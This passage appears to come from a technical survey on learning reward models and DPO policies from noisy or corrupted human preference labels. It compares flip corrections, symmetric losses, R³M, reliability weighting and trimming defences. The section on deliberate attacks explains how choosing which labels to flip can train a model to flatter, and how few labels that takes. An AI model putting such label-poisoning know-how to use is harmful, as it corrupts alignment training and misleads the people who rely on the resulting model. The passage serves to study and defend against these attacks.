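The largest gains were against false next states, where the Hopper's score under random corruption rose from 1.3 to 51.5. When Yang and colleagues removed the changes one at a time, removing the Huber loss reduced performance the most. Robust IQL still lost 17% of its clean-data score under random corruption and 22% under adversarial corruption. Plain imitation, which ignores rewards, lost only 0.4% under random corruption, but its average score was 23.7.

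The theory for the Huber loss assumes that the errors in the targets average zero, so it covers heavy-tailed errors but not an adversary who pushes the targets in one direction. The evidence of success against adversarial corruption is experimental and covers only particular attacks. At 30% corruption, the worst-case bounds for fixed datasets guarantee almost nothing, so these attacks must have been far from the worst possible.

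The sharper guarantees that followed in 2025 and 2026 cover tabular methods, not neural networks. Maity and Mitra leave the extension to function approximation for future work. Their batched method also stores every reward and next-state value from an epoch by state and action, so there would be almost nothing to average for a network that rarely receives the same state twice.

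## How can a reward model be learned when some preference labels are wrong?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of those where the first preference had been slight. Different people also disagree. The human raters in *TaP* (2025) agreed on close to 80% of 300 comparisons, compared with 60–75% in earlier work. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites reports of more than 25% noise in popular datasets such as HH-RLHF, a collection of dialogues rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

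### Disagreement without error

Honest raters often disagree under the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward difference is 2, each rater picks the better response 88% of the time, and two independent raters agree 79% of the time. The agreement rate in *TaP* is therefore consistent with a dataset that has no errors, and equally consistent with raters who all share the same firm preference but hit the wrong button 11% of the time.

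The language models used as raters in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. This agreement doesn't necessarily mean they made fewer errors, because similar models can make the same mistakes.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things that a label can record. A rater may have no view, for example about two routine greetings, and answer only because an answer is required. Another may form a view on the spot that would change with the wording of the question. One rater may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive, so they answer different questions. And some raters simply want different things. Random flips model the first case fairly well but the others poorly.

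Inconsistent ratings don't necessarily cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Some teams delete the comparisons on which raters disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because the raters could not reach consensus. This removes some errors, but also evidence about which choices are close.

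### How random flips shrink rewards

Suppose a fraction p of honest labels favour response A over response B, and each label then flips with probability ε. The observed fraction is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) shows that the DPO loss for a pair is minimised when the reward difference equals the log-odds of the observed fraction, log(q/(1 − q)), instead of the correct value, log(p/(1 − p)). An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model uses the same loss, so it has the same problem. At a 20% flip rate, the differences shrink as follows.

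| True preference probability | True log-odds | Observed probability | Observed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.79 | 1.35 |

However strong the true preference, the observed log-odds stay below log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

The learned reward still ranks each pair correctly, but the policy changes less than it should. Suppose β = 0.5 in the RLHF objective, two responses start out equally likely, and the better one is truly preferred with probability 0.9. Training on clean labels makes the better response 81 times as likely as the other, but flipping 20% of the labels reduces this ratio to about 8. Lowering β could correct this for one pair but not for all of them, because flips shrink strong preferences by a larger factor than weak ones.

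Preference data with flipped labels may not fit any reward function exactly. Suppose A beats B with log-odds of 2.20, and B beats C by the same amount. Differences in reward add up, so A should beat C with log-odds of 4.39. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the observed log-odds fall to 1.05 for each of the first two comparisons and 1.34 for A against C, but the first two add up to 2.09. The reward model can't match all three values, so the result depends on which pairs the designer happened to collect.

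Flipped labels do less harm if the designer only needs to know which response is better. Im and Li prove that when the two kinds of example are well separated and there is enough data, a model fine-tuned for a limited number of steps ranks almost all new pairs correctly unless the flip rate is close to one half. When the examples overlap more, the amount of data required rises steeply with the flip rate.

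### One bad comparison with extreme features

The Bradley–Terry loss on a comparison with margin m is L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)). Minimizing it increases the margin, and the size of the gradient with respect to m is σ(−m). This is close to 1 when the reward strongly contradicts the label and never exceeds 1, so the influence of a label is bounded even without any robust modification.

A single wrong label can greatly change the learned reward when the two responses have very different features. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a comparison changes the weights in proportion to σ(−m) times the difference between the two responses' features, where m is the reward of the response labeled better minus the reward of the other. σ(−m) is always below 1, but the difference in features can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the only feature is the number of correct facts in an answer. In 100 comparisons,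 one answer has one more fact than the other, and raters prefer it 73 times. The estimated reward is then 0.99 per fact. Now add a comparison in which one answer has 100 more facts, but the rater chooses the other one by mistake. The estimate falls to −0.01. A correct label would have left it almost unchanged.

Fitting a linear Bradley–Terry reward is a form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) prove in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression* that adding two outliers per feature is enough to push all the weights in a logistic regression towards zero, however large the dataset. Added outliers can't drive the weights to infinity, as a single outlier can in ordinary linear regression. The proof places two observations at the same extreme value of each feature and gives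 them opposite labels. Any weight on that feature that isn't close to zero would make one of the two labels extremely unlikely, while a weight of zero gives each a loss of only log 2. The breakdown point is therefore zero in large samples.

This kind of breakdown is easy to miss because the standard errors stay small, whereas they become very large when the weights do. Croux and colleagues added one outlier to a classic dataset of 39 observations on blood-vessel constriction, and the share of observations the model classified correctly fell to nearly 50%.

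One remedy is to ignore observations with unusual features, judged against a robust estimate of the features' centre and spread. This protected the estimates in a simulation that added 11 bad observations to 100 good ones. *Robust Inference with Binary Data* (Victoria-Feser, 2002) treats wrong labels and extreme features as separate problems.

The danger is somewhat smaller in language models because they normalise their internal features. Im and Li found that the length of the final feature vector in Llama-3.1-8B varied by less than 1% across examples, so the difference between two of these vectors can't be much longer than twice the usual length. This limits a comparison's influence on the last layer, but not necessarily on the rest of the network.

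### Correcting for a known flip rate

If the designer knows the flip rate ε, the direct approach is to include the flips in the likelihood and minimise −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]. With enough data, the minimum for each pair is at the true log-odds.

Conservative DPO, a popular shortcut, instead minimises (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m), which gives the opposite of each label a weight of ε. Flipped labels already shrink the learned reward differences, and this loss shrinks them further. If the true preference probability is 0.9 and 20% of labels are flipped, the true reward difference is 2.20, but ordinary DPO learns 1.05 and conservative DPO with ε = 0.2 learns 0.59.

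Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

If each preference label is flipped with known probability ε below 1/2, the ordinary loss L(m) can be replaced with [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)]/(1 − 2ε), where m is the margin by which the model favours the response labelled as better. Flipping a label changes the sign of m. Averaging the new loss over correct and flipped labels cancels the L(−m) terms and leaves exactly L(m), the loss on the clean label. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a suboptimality gap of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε) for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features, up to a normalising term, when the n comparisons cover those features well. Matching the guarantee for clean labels takes about 2.8 times as much data at ε = 20% and 25 times as much at 40%.

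Robust DPO corrects for wrong labels on average but does not identify which ones are wrong. At a flip rate ε of 20%, a label that strongly contradicts the model's current preference has a gradient weight of 1.33, compared with 1 in ordinary DPO. The loss on a single pair also has no lower limit. At the same flip rate, it is about −10 for a margin of 30 and keeps falling as the margin grows. Most datasets have one label per pair, so a flexible model could push every margin towards infinity unless the designer limits the rewards or stops training early. The flip rate is also unknown in practice, so Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing it by cross-validation.

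### Symmetric losses

Some losses remove the need to know ε. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, use losses for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) is a constant K. The average loss under random flips is then

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

Let m be the reward of the response labelled as preferred minus the reward of the other response. Suppose the losses at m and −m always add up to the same constant K. If each label is flipped independently with the same probability, below one half, the flips only rescale the expected loss and add a constant, so the best reward function stays the same. The sigmoid loss σ(−m) meets this condition with K = 1.

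In exchange, the designer loses information about how strong preferences are. If 51% of raters prefer a response, the sigmoid loss for that pair is lowest at an infinite margin, just as it would be if 99% did. Nishimori and colleagues prove that a reward ranking every pair of responses correctly leads to a better policy than the starting one. This result does not guarantee the best trade-off between reward and distance from the starting policy.

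They also claim that their result covers one-sided errors, such as those of a rater who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. They argue that swapping the two responses reverses the label, so the errors even out. This argument holds for a rater who tends to choose whichever response comes first on the screen, provided the order is random, but it fails if the reward model can detect GPT-4's style. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 40% of comparisons, and raters wrongly choose it in 40% of the rest. A reward that always favours GPT-4 is right in 40% of comparisons but agrees with 64% of the labels, while one that always favours GPT-3.5 is right in 60% but agrees with only 36%. A symmetric loss is therefore lower for the reward that favours GPT-4, even though that reward is less accurate.

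### Hedging against uncertain labels

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss under the worst distribution that is close to the observed data. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) applied it to DPO. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that an imaginary adversary who can alter the whole distribution may put most of the weight on very unlikely prompts. Theirs can change only the preference probability of each pair, from the observed value q to any value p with

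(p − q)² ≤ ρq(1 − q),

where ρ sets the amount of caution. The worst p lies at one end of this range, on the side that contradicts the model. Since L(−m) − L(m) = m, hedging amounts to adding a penalty of √(ρq(1 − q)) × |m| to the usual loss, as long as p stays between 0 and 1.

If seven out of ten raters prefer one response and ρ = 0.1, the learned difference in reward falls from 0.85 to 0.22. The method shrinks reward differences where raters are divided, which adds to the shrinkage that flipped labels already cause. With one label per pair, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty vanishes and the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

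### R³M: an offset for every comparison

All of these methods apply the same rule to every label. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison its own offset δ, so that the probability of the observed label becomes σ(m + δ). A large offset explains away a label that the reward contradicts. To keep offsets rare, their method, called R³M, charges a price λ per unit and minimises the sum over all comparisons of

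−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|.

Hold the reward fixed and consider one comparison. A negative offset would increase both terms, so δ is zero or positive. Increasing δ lowers the first term at the rate σ(−m − δ) and raises the second at the rate λ. If σ(−m) is at most λ, an offset isn't worth its price. Otherwise δ grows until the two rates are equal, which happens when m + δ = log((1 − λ)/λ). Calling this value c,

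δ = max(c − m, 0).

Substituting this back leaves a loss that depends only on the margin. It is L(m) when m is at least c, and −log(1 − λ) + λ(c − m) when m is below c. The second piece is a straight line, so the pull of a comparison is

min(σ(−m), λ).

R³M therefore limits the pull of each label, as Huber's estimator limits the pull of each observation. With λ = 0.2, the cut-off c is 1.39. If the reward of the response labeled as worse is 4 units higher than that of the other response, the label's pull is 0.2 instead of 0.98.

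The table compares the pulls for a flip rate of 20% and λ = 0.2.

| Method | Loss at margin m | Pull at m = −4 | Pull at m = 0 | Pull at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | L(m) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Conservative DPO | (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) | 0.78 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| Exact flip likelihood | −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)] | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Robust DPO | [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)]/(1 − 2ε) | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
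| Sigmoid loss | σ(−m) | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| R³M | L(m), then a straight line below c | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The exact flip likelihood and the sigmoid loss give almost no weight to labels that the reward model strongly contradicts. In this they resemble Hampel's redescending estimators, and their results are just as sensitive to where the optimization starts.

In *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, She and Owen (2010) had studied the same construction in linear regression. They add an offset to each observation, penalize its absolute size, and prove that the result is Huber's regression estimator. They also show that Huber's method has a breakdown point of zero in regression, unlike in estimating a single average, because extreme feature values can magnify an observation's otherwise limited influence. On a standard test dataset with ten planted outliers among 75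 observations, the method missed all ten and flagged four good observations. Replacing the penalty with a rule that does not shrink large offsets identified all ten correctly.

R³M has this weakness too. In the example with the 100 extra facts, λ = 0.2 gives an estimated reward of −0.02 per fact, no better than ordinary maximum likelihood.

The cap also distorts honest preferences. With λ = 0.2 and many ratings of a pair, a 56% preference produces a reward difference of 1.68, although its log-odds are only 0.24. The cap limits the pull of both the majority's and the minority's labels until the reward difference passes 1.39, so the learned difference overstates the majority's preference. A larger λ reduces this distortion but gives less protection against wrong labels.

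### What the R³M theorem guarantees

Bukharin and colleagues prove that when the number of outliers s is small, R³M can learn the reward as accurately as if there were none. For a table of |S| prompts and |A| responses, they bound the squared error by a constant times (s + |S||A|)/n.

The theorem sets λ = 1/n in a version of the objective that averages the log-likelihood over the n comparisons but doesn't average the penalty. Raising one offset then lowers the average loss at a rate of σ(−m)/n but raises the penalty at a rate of 1/n, which is always larger, so every offset is zero at the optimum. This corresponds to λ = 1 in the per-comparison scale used above.

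At the stated λ, R³M is therefore ordinary maximum likelihood, and the theorem bounds the error of ordinary maximum likelihood when a small number of labels are bad. It doesn't show that the offsets help or that they identify outliers. The bound is useful only if the share of outliers shrinks as the dataset grows. With 10% outliers, the constants make the bound larger than the largest error possible under the theorem's assumptions.

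### Does R³M help in practice?

The experiments use smaller values of λ, so the offsets do have an effect. Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on preferences with three kinds of error, each at three levels. On average, R³M did better than ordinary reward learning in 26 of the 27 cases, although the results of individual runs often overlapped. With moderately noisy labels, for example, R³M raised the Hopper's return from 41% to 65% of what it achieved with the true reward.

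In the language experiments, Llama-2 7B was fine-tuned on existing human preferences with no added label errors. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each method's answers with those of the starting model on 800 prompts per task.

| | DPO | R³M with DPO | Share of comparisons with a positive offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue win rate | 59.9% | 64.1% | 1.2% |
| Summarisation win rate | 57.7% | 62.1% | 10.8% |

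With 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gains are encouraging but not large compared with this error. On summarisation, a simpler method that trains once, deletes the comparisons with low margins and trains again did slightly better, at 62.6%, but used twice as much compute.

A positive offset means only that the margin is below the cut-off, which depends on λ. Honest raters choose the worse response 12% of the time when the true difference is 2, so even 10.8% need not indicate any errors. Bukharin and colleagues read the last column as a sign of noisy labels, and Claude 3 did agree less often with the labels that had offsets.

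### Reliability weights

A method published in October 2026 can reverse a suspicious label as well as discount it. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and model the probability of the observed label as

wσ(m) + (1 − w)σ(−m).

A weight of 1 trusts the label, one half ignores it, and 0 reverses it. Training starts with ordinary DPO and then alternates between two steps:

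1. Divide each margin by a robust measure of the margins' spread. Keep the weight at 1 if the model agrees with the label or only mildly disagrees, and lower it otherwise.
2. Update the policy using the new weights.

The penalty on low weights levels off, so the method can reverse a label and incur only a finite penalty. Luo and colleagues chose this kind of penalty because of She and Owen's findings about penalties that grow at a constant rate.

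They also prove a limit on how well any method can tell whether a single label has been reversed. Suppose the true reward is known and the label is equally likely to have been reversed or not. Even the best guess will be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true difference in reward between the two responses, which is 12% for a difference of 2. Identifying every reversed label in a dataset of 20,000 comparisons would require differences of around 10, at which an honest rater would choose the worse response about once in 20,000 times.

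In simulations that flipped only the labels of clear-cut comparisons, the method flagged 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the correct ones. A version with offsets like R³M's flagged 99% of the flipped labels but also 35% of the correct ones.

In a test on a real language model with 1.5 billion parameters, they flipped some of the labels in about 20,000 comparisons and fine-tuned the model. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the original labels.

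| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO, true flip rate | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO, true flip rate | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, mixes every label with its opposite in proportions that depend on the margin. Its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance, yet its win rates matched those of reliability weighting. Reliability weighting was better at finding flips, but it flagged only about 30% of them, and at least half of its flags were wrong. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, so the gains can't come mainly from finding flipped labels. The original data may contain errors of its own, or both methods may keep the model from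 becoming overconfident.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency theorems don't cover the settings they used for the language model. The theorems also require the first DPO fit to point in roughly the right direction. If the errors depend on the content of the responses, even a minority of flipped labels can violate this condition.

### Influence functions as a search tool

Hampel's influence function can also help to find suspect labels. For a linear reward, removing comparison i changes the weights θ by approximately

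−H⁻¹ σ(−mᵢ) xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the feature difference between the response labelled better and the other, and H is the sum of σ(m)σ(−m)xxᵀ over the comparisons. A designer with a small set of trusted comparisons can then estimate how removing each label would change the loss on that set, and ask for a second opinion on the labels whose removal would help most.

An extreme comparison can pull the reward into agreement with its own label, so looking only for labels that the model contradicts can miss a wrong one. In the example with the 100 extra facts, the fitted reward of −0.01 per fact gives the misclicked label a margin of +1.2, so the label looks correct. Removing that comparison would raise the reward by 1.01 per fact. The formula predicts a rise of only 0.01 if H includes the comparison, but 0.93 if H leaves it out. She and Owen recommend leave-one-out measures in linear regression for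 the same reason.

Even leave-one-out measures can fail when several labels are bad. If a second rater makes the same mistake on a similar pair, removing either label changes the reward by less than 0.01, because the other label still keeps the reward near zero. Yiyuan She and Art Owen call this masking. They call the opposite failure swamping, in which outliers distort the fit so much that good observations look bad. For a large neural network, H is also too big to compute exactly, so any influence score is an approximation.

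### Are minority preferences outliers?

A method that looks for labels at odds with the rest of the data may pick out labels from people who sincerely disagree. Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias among the causes of incorrect labels, but a reward model cannot distinguish an annotator's bias from their values.

Suppose 90% of people prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, with a reward difference of 2, and the other 10% prefer the gentle answer just as strongly. About 80% of labels will favour the blunt answer, the same share as if everyone preferred it by 2 and 10% of labels were flipped at random. Ordinary Bradley–Terry learning gives the blunt answer an advantage of 1.4. Correcting for a 10% flip rate raises this to 2, the value that the majority's labels alone would give. Reliability weighting can even train the model on the opposite of what the minority said. With one anonymous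 label per comparison, no loss can distinguish a minority preference from random label errors, because both produce identical data.

Recording who gave each label makes it possible to distinguish a real minority preference from random flips. If each rater judges five such pairs, about one rater in twenty will choose the gentle answer every time when there is a real minority, but only about one in 3,500 will when labels are flipped at random. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend similar consistency checks, such as repeating questions later and rewording them, before treating a label as a preference. They would exclude or discount only responses that fail these checks, and would represent stable disagreements instead of averaging them out.

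Leaving errors in the data doesn't protect minorities either, because a small group supplies few labels and a modest number of careless labels can outweigh its views. But a consistency filter may remove more labels from some groups, if they are less familiar with the task and answer less consistently. It also can't detect a rater who misreads the instructions the same way every time.

With several ratings per pair, a model can learn how divided people are. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on the share of raters who favour each response, using four public datasets. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trains automatic raters to predict the whole distribution of human judgments, on the grounds that disagreement about subjective questions is often reproducible. Neither approach determines whose preference the policy should follow. A single reward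 still ranks the responses the same way for everyone, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) questions whether one reward model can capture such diverse preferences.

The objection is therefore strongest against automatically correcting anonymous labels, as the language-model experiments with R³M and reliability weighting did. A designer who knows which rater gave each label can at least check whose labels a method would overrule. But consistent disagreement doesn't prove that raters are sincere, because raters who coordinate on false labels can be as consistent as a genuine minority.

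## What if some raters mislead the learner on purpose?

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 comparisons includes 100 in which a plain answer competes with a flattering one, and honest raters choose the plain answer in 80 of them. Bradley–Terry learning then gives plain answers a reward advantage of log(80/20) = 1.39. If 50 of the 1,000 labels flip at random, about five of the flips fall on these 100 comparisons, so plain answers still win about 77 times and their advantage shrinks to 1.21. But someone who can choose which 50 labels to flip can pick only comparisons that plain answers won. Plain answers then win only 30 times and their advantage becomes −0.85, so the model learns to flatter.

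Random flips at rates below one half only weaken a preference, whereas flips chosen by an attacker can all shift the learned preferences in the same direction. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) flipped 30% of the labels in a dataset of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and trained DPO on the result. They then calculated the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns on the original labels. The divergence was 0.041 for random flips and about seven times as large, 0.289, for flips aimed at a target policy.

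### How many labels does an attacker need?

The answer depends on what the attacker can change. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Nika and co-authors that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need a great many to mislead offline RLHF. Yang's group contrasts this with its own earlier finding that flipping a small, well-chosen subset of existing labels can be enough.

The number of labels an attacker needs also depends on how much the attacker wants to change. In the new experiments, the hypothetical attacker wanted to push the policy as far in the wrong direction as honest training would push it in the right one. With 5% of the labels, the attack left about 70% of the required change in the training gradient unmatched. The unmatched share fell to about half with 10% of the labels and to 10–17% with 30%. Reversing a single preference takes far fewer labels. In the example with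 flattering answers, flipping 31 labels, or 3% of the dataset, would be enough.

### Leaving out the least likely labels

Mandal and colleagues defend against an attacker who can rewrite up to a fraction ε of the comparisons, including the responses as well as the labels. Each comparison is between two trajectories, which are runs of H states and actions, and the reward is linear in d known features. Let x be the features of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other. The version for data that cover every feature splits the dataset at random into three parts and works as follows:

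1. Use the first part to make a robust estimate of how the values of x vary and correlate.
2. Rescale the second part so that honest values of x vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening. Then remove extreme points with a filter like the one for high-dimensional means.
3. Fit the reward to the remaining comparisons by trimmed maximum likelihood.
4. Use the third part to learn a policy for that reward, with an offline method that also resists corruption.

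Trimmed maximum likelihood looks for the reward weights θ and the subset S, containing a fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons, that together maximise

Σ log σ(θ·x), summed over the comparisons in S.

There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to leave out 50 comparisons from 1,000, which is too many to try, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It keeps the comparisons that the current reward explains best, then refits the reward to them. Neither step can worsen the fit to the kept comparisons, and the algorithm stops when a round improves the fit by less than ε². It may not find the best solution overall, but Mandal and colleagues prove that its solution is good enough for their guarantee.

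The alternating steps can handle false labels but not false features, because one comparison with extreme features can dominate every refit. Whitening and filtering therefore come first.

Trimming can remove honest labels, because some of them are among the labels that a reward explains worst. Suppose raters judge the same pair of responses 1,000 times and the true difference in reward is 2, so about 881 of the judgments favor the better response. The table shows what happens if the designer trims 5% of the labels.

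| Labels for and against the better response | Ordinary estimate | Trimmed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack: 881 to 119 | 2.00 | 2.55 |
| 50 flips against it: 831 to 169 | 1.59 | 1.94 |
| 50 flips in its favour: 931 to 69 | 2.60 | 3.89 |

Trimming almost completely repairs an attack on the majority's view, but it makes an attack that exaggerates that view worse.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

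When the comparisons contain little information about some kinds of behaviour, the fitted reward can be badly wrong there. In this case, Mandal and colleagues keep every reward that explains the data nearly as well as the fitted one, with a tolerance that grows with ε. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case performance across these rewards. They measure performance relative to a fixed reference policy, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

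The algorithm searches for the worst reward by stepping downhill, which requires the slope at each step. An existing robust method for offline learning, from Zhang and colleagues, returns only the value of the best policy for a given reward, with an error of order √ε. The slope then has to be estimated by comparing the values of two nearby rewards. If the rewards are a distance μ apart, the error in the slope is about √ε/μ, but a larger μ makes the comparison a less accurate measure of the local slope. The best choice of μ leaves an error of order ε^(1/4). Mandal and colleagues therefore built another method that also returns the average features of the best policy. These features give the slope directly, so the error stays at order √ε.

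| Coverage assumption | Guaranteed suboptimality gap | Dependence on ε | Its value at ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: the data vary by at least ξ in every feature direction | (H³ + √(Hd))/ξ × ε^(1−o(1)) | Almost linear | 0.09 |
| Relative condition number: the target policy's features vary at most α times as much as the data's in any direction | H²dκ√(αε) + H^(5/4) d^(3/4) (αε)^(1/4) | ε^(1/4) when ε is small | 0.32 |
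| Generalised coverage ratio: a stricter measure of how well the data cover the target policy's average features is at most ν | νκH²d^(3/2)√ε | √ε | 0.10 |

The table omits constants and logarithms, and κ is large when some preferences are nearly unanimous. The √ε guarantee also needs a bounded condition number. Here ε^(1−o(1)) stands for ε × exp(√log(1/ε)), so at 1% corruption the guarantee under uniform coverage is hardly better than the √ε guarantee. The advantage is clearer at 0.01% corruption, where uniform coverage gives 0.002 and √ε is 0.01.

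These results are more about what is possible than about practical methods. The method with the ε^(1/4) guarantee solves an offline learning problem about H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ times, which is about three trillion for H = d = 10 and ε = 1%. All the versions require the value of ε in advance, and Mandal and colleagues have tested their approach only in a simulated grid world.

### Finding the comparisons that could do the most damage

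Trimmed likelihood discards labels that disagree with the fitted reward. Yang and colleagues instead discard the comparisons whose labels would do the most damage if they were false, regardless of whether they are false.

They can work this out before training if the policy is log-linear, meaning that π(y|x) is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)) for known features ψ. Let v be the features of the response labelled better minus those of the other. The normalising terms cancel, so the DPO margin is

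m = β(θ·v − b),

where b is the log of how much more likely the starting policy is to give the response labelled better than the other. The loss is −log σ(m), and its gradient with respect to θ is −βσ(−m)v. Flipping the label reverses the signs of v, b and m, so the gradient becomes βσ(m)v. The flip has therefore changed the gradient by

βσ(m)v + βσ(−m)v = βv,

because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1. This change doesn't depend on θ, so it is the same at every stage of training. Its length, s = β‖v‖, is also the same whichever response the observed label favours. The defender can therefore rank all the comparisons by s without knowing which ones the attacker changed.

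By the same algebra, a correction for random flips can make an attack worse. The robust DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues multiplies the effect of each flip by 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, so a 30% flip rate gives a factor of 2.5. This restores the clean gradient on average if the flips are random, but it also amplifies the effect of flips that raters choose on purpose.

### What trimming removes and what it leaves

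Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the largest s, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives the comparison ranked r a weight of exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ), so the highest-ranked comparisons count least. A small τ gives almost the same result as Trim-K, and a very large τ gives ordinary DPO.

Yang and colleagues split the error of Trim-K into two parts. Let N be the number of comparisons and δ the largest s that remains after trimming. Compared with DPO on clean data, the average gradient is off by at most

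(Kδ + the sum of the K largest s)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first fraction bounds the bias from discarding good data, which the defence does even if nobody attacks. The second bounds the effect of flips that survive the trimming, since there are at most K of them and each shifts the gradient by at most δ.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 comparisons have s = 2 and the rest have s = 0.2. An attacker with 100 flips can shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by up to 0.2. After trimming, the attack can shift it by only 0.022, but the limit on the bias from trimming is 0.22. Together these give a guarantee of 0.242, which is worse than the 0.2 without a defence. This is true in general, because K flips cannot shift ordinary DPO's gradient by more than the sum of the K largest s divided by N, and the limit for Trim-K already includes that term. Trimming helps only when the actual bias is much smaller than its limit,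 which happens if the discarded comparisons would train the model in much the same way as the others.

Yang and colleagues also prove that the learned policy stays close to the clean one throughout training if the parameters stay within a fixed distance of their starting point. The deviation can be large when the loss is nearly flat in some direction. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where θ₀ is the starting point, reduces the deviation but introduces its own bias.

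### Does trimming work?

The first test used the Reddit comparisons, and each attack flipped 30% of the labels. The table gives the KL divergence from DPO on clean labels, so lower is better.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest s | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
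| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Robust DPO, told the flip rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

In the column without an attack, the defender correctly sets K to zero. Trimming 30% of clean data gives a divergence of 0.018, the same divergence Trim-K has when the attacker flips the comparisons with the largest s. Trimming removes every false label in that attack, so the remaining error is all bias from the defence.

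The targeted attack is harder to stop because Trim-K removed only 42% of its flipped labels. Trimming lowered the share of false labels from 30% to 25%, but it also removed about 28,000 correct ones, and the result was worse than ordinary DPO. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement against this attack, and adding trimming reduced the divergence by only another 9%. WDPO, a method designed for changes in the data distribution, did better still at 0.103, although it scored 0.096 even without an attack.

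Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which is the source of the Reddit comparisons. The divergences in these experiments cover only two responses per prompt, so they are not comparable with those above.

| Dataset and share flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty | Soft-Trim-K with penalty |
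|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| SHP, 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| HH-RLHF, 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| UltraFeedback, 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback, 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.031 |

At 5%, all the methods with a penalty ended up further from the clean policy than undefended DPO did. A designer who expects a small attack might do better without these defences.

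The policies in these tests were log-linear models over fixed text features, not language models. In a neural network, the effect of a flip changes during training, so the ranking goes out of date. In a test with a very small network, recalculating the scores every 500 steps improved the result for Trim-K with the penalty from 0.115 to 0.106. The result for DPO was 0.213.

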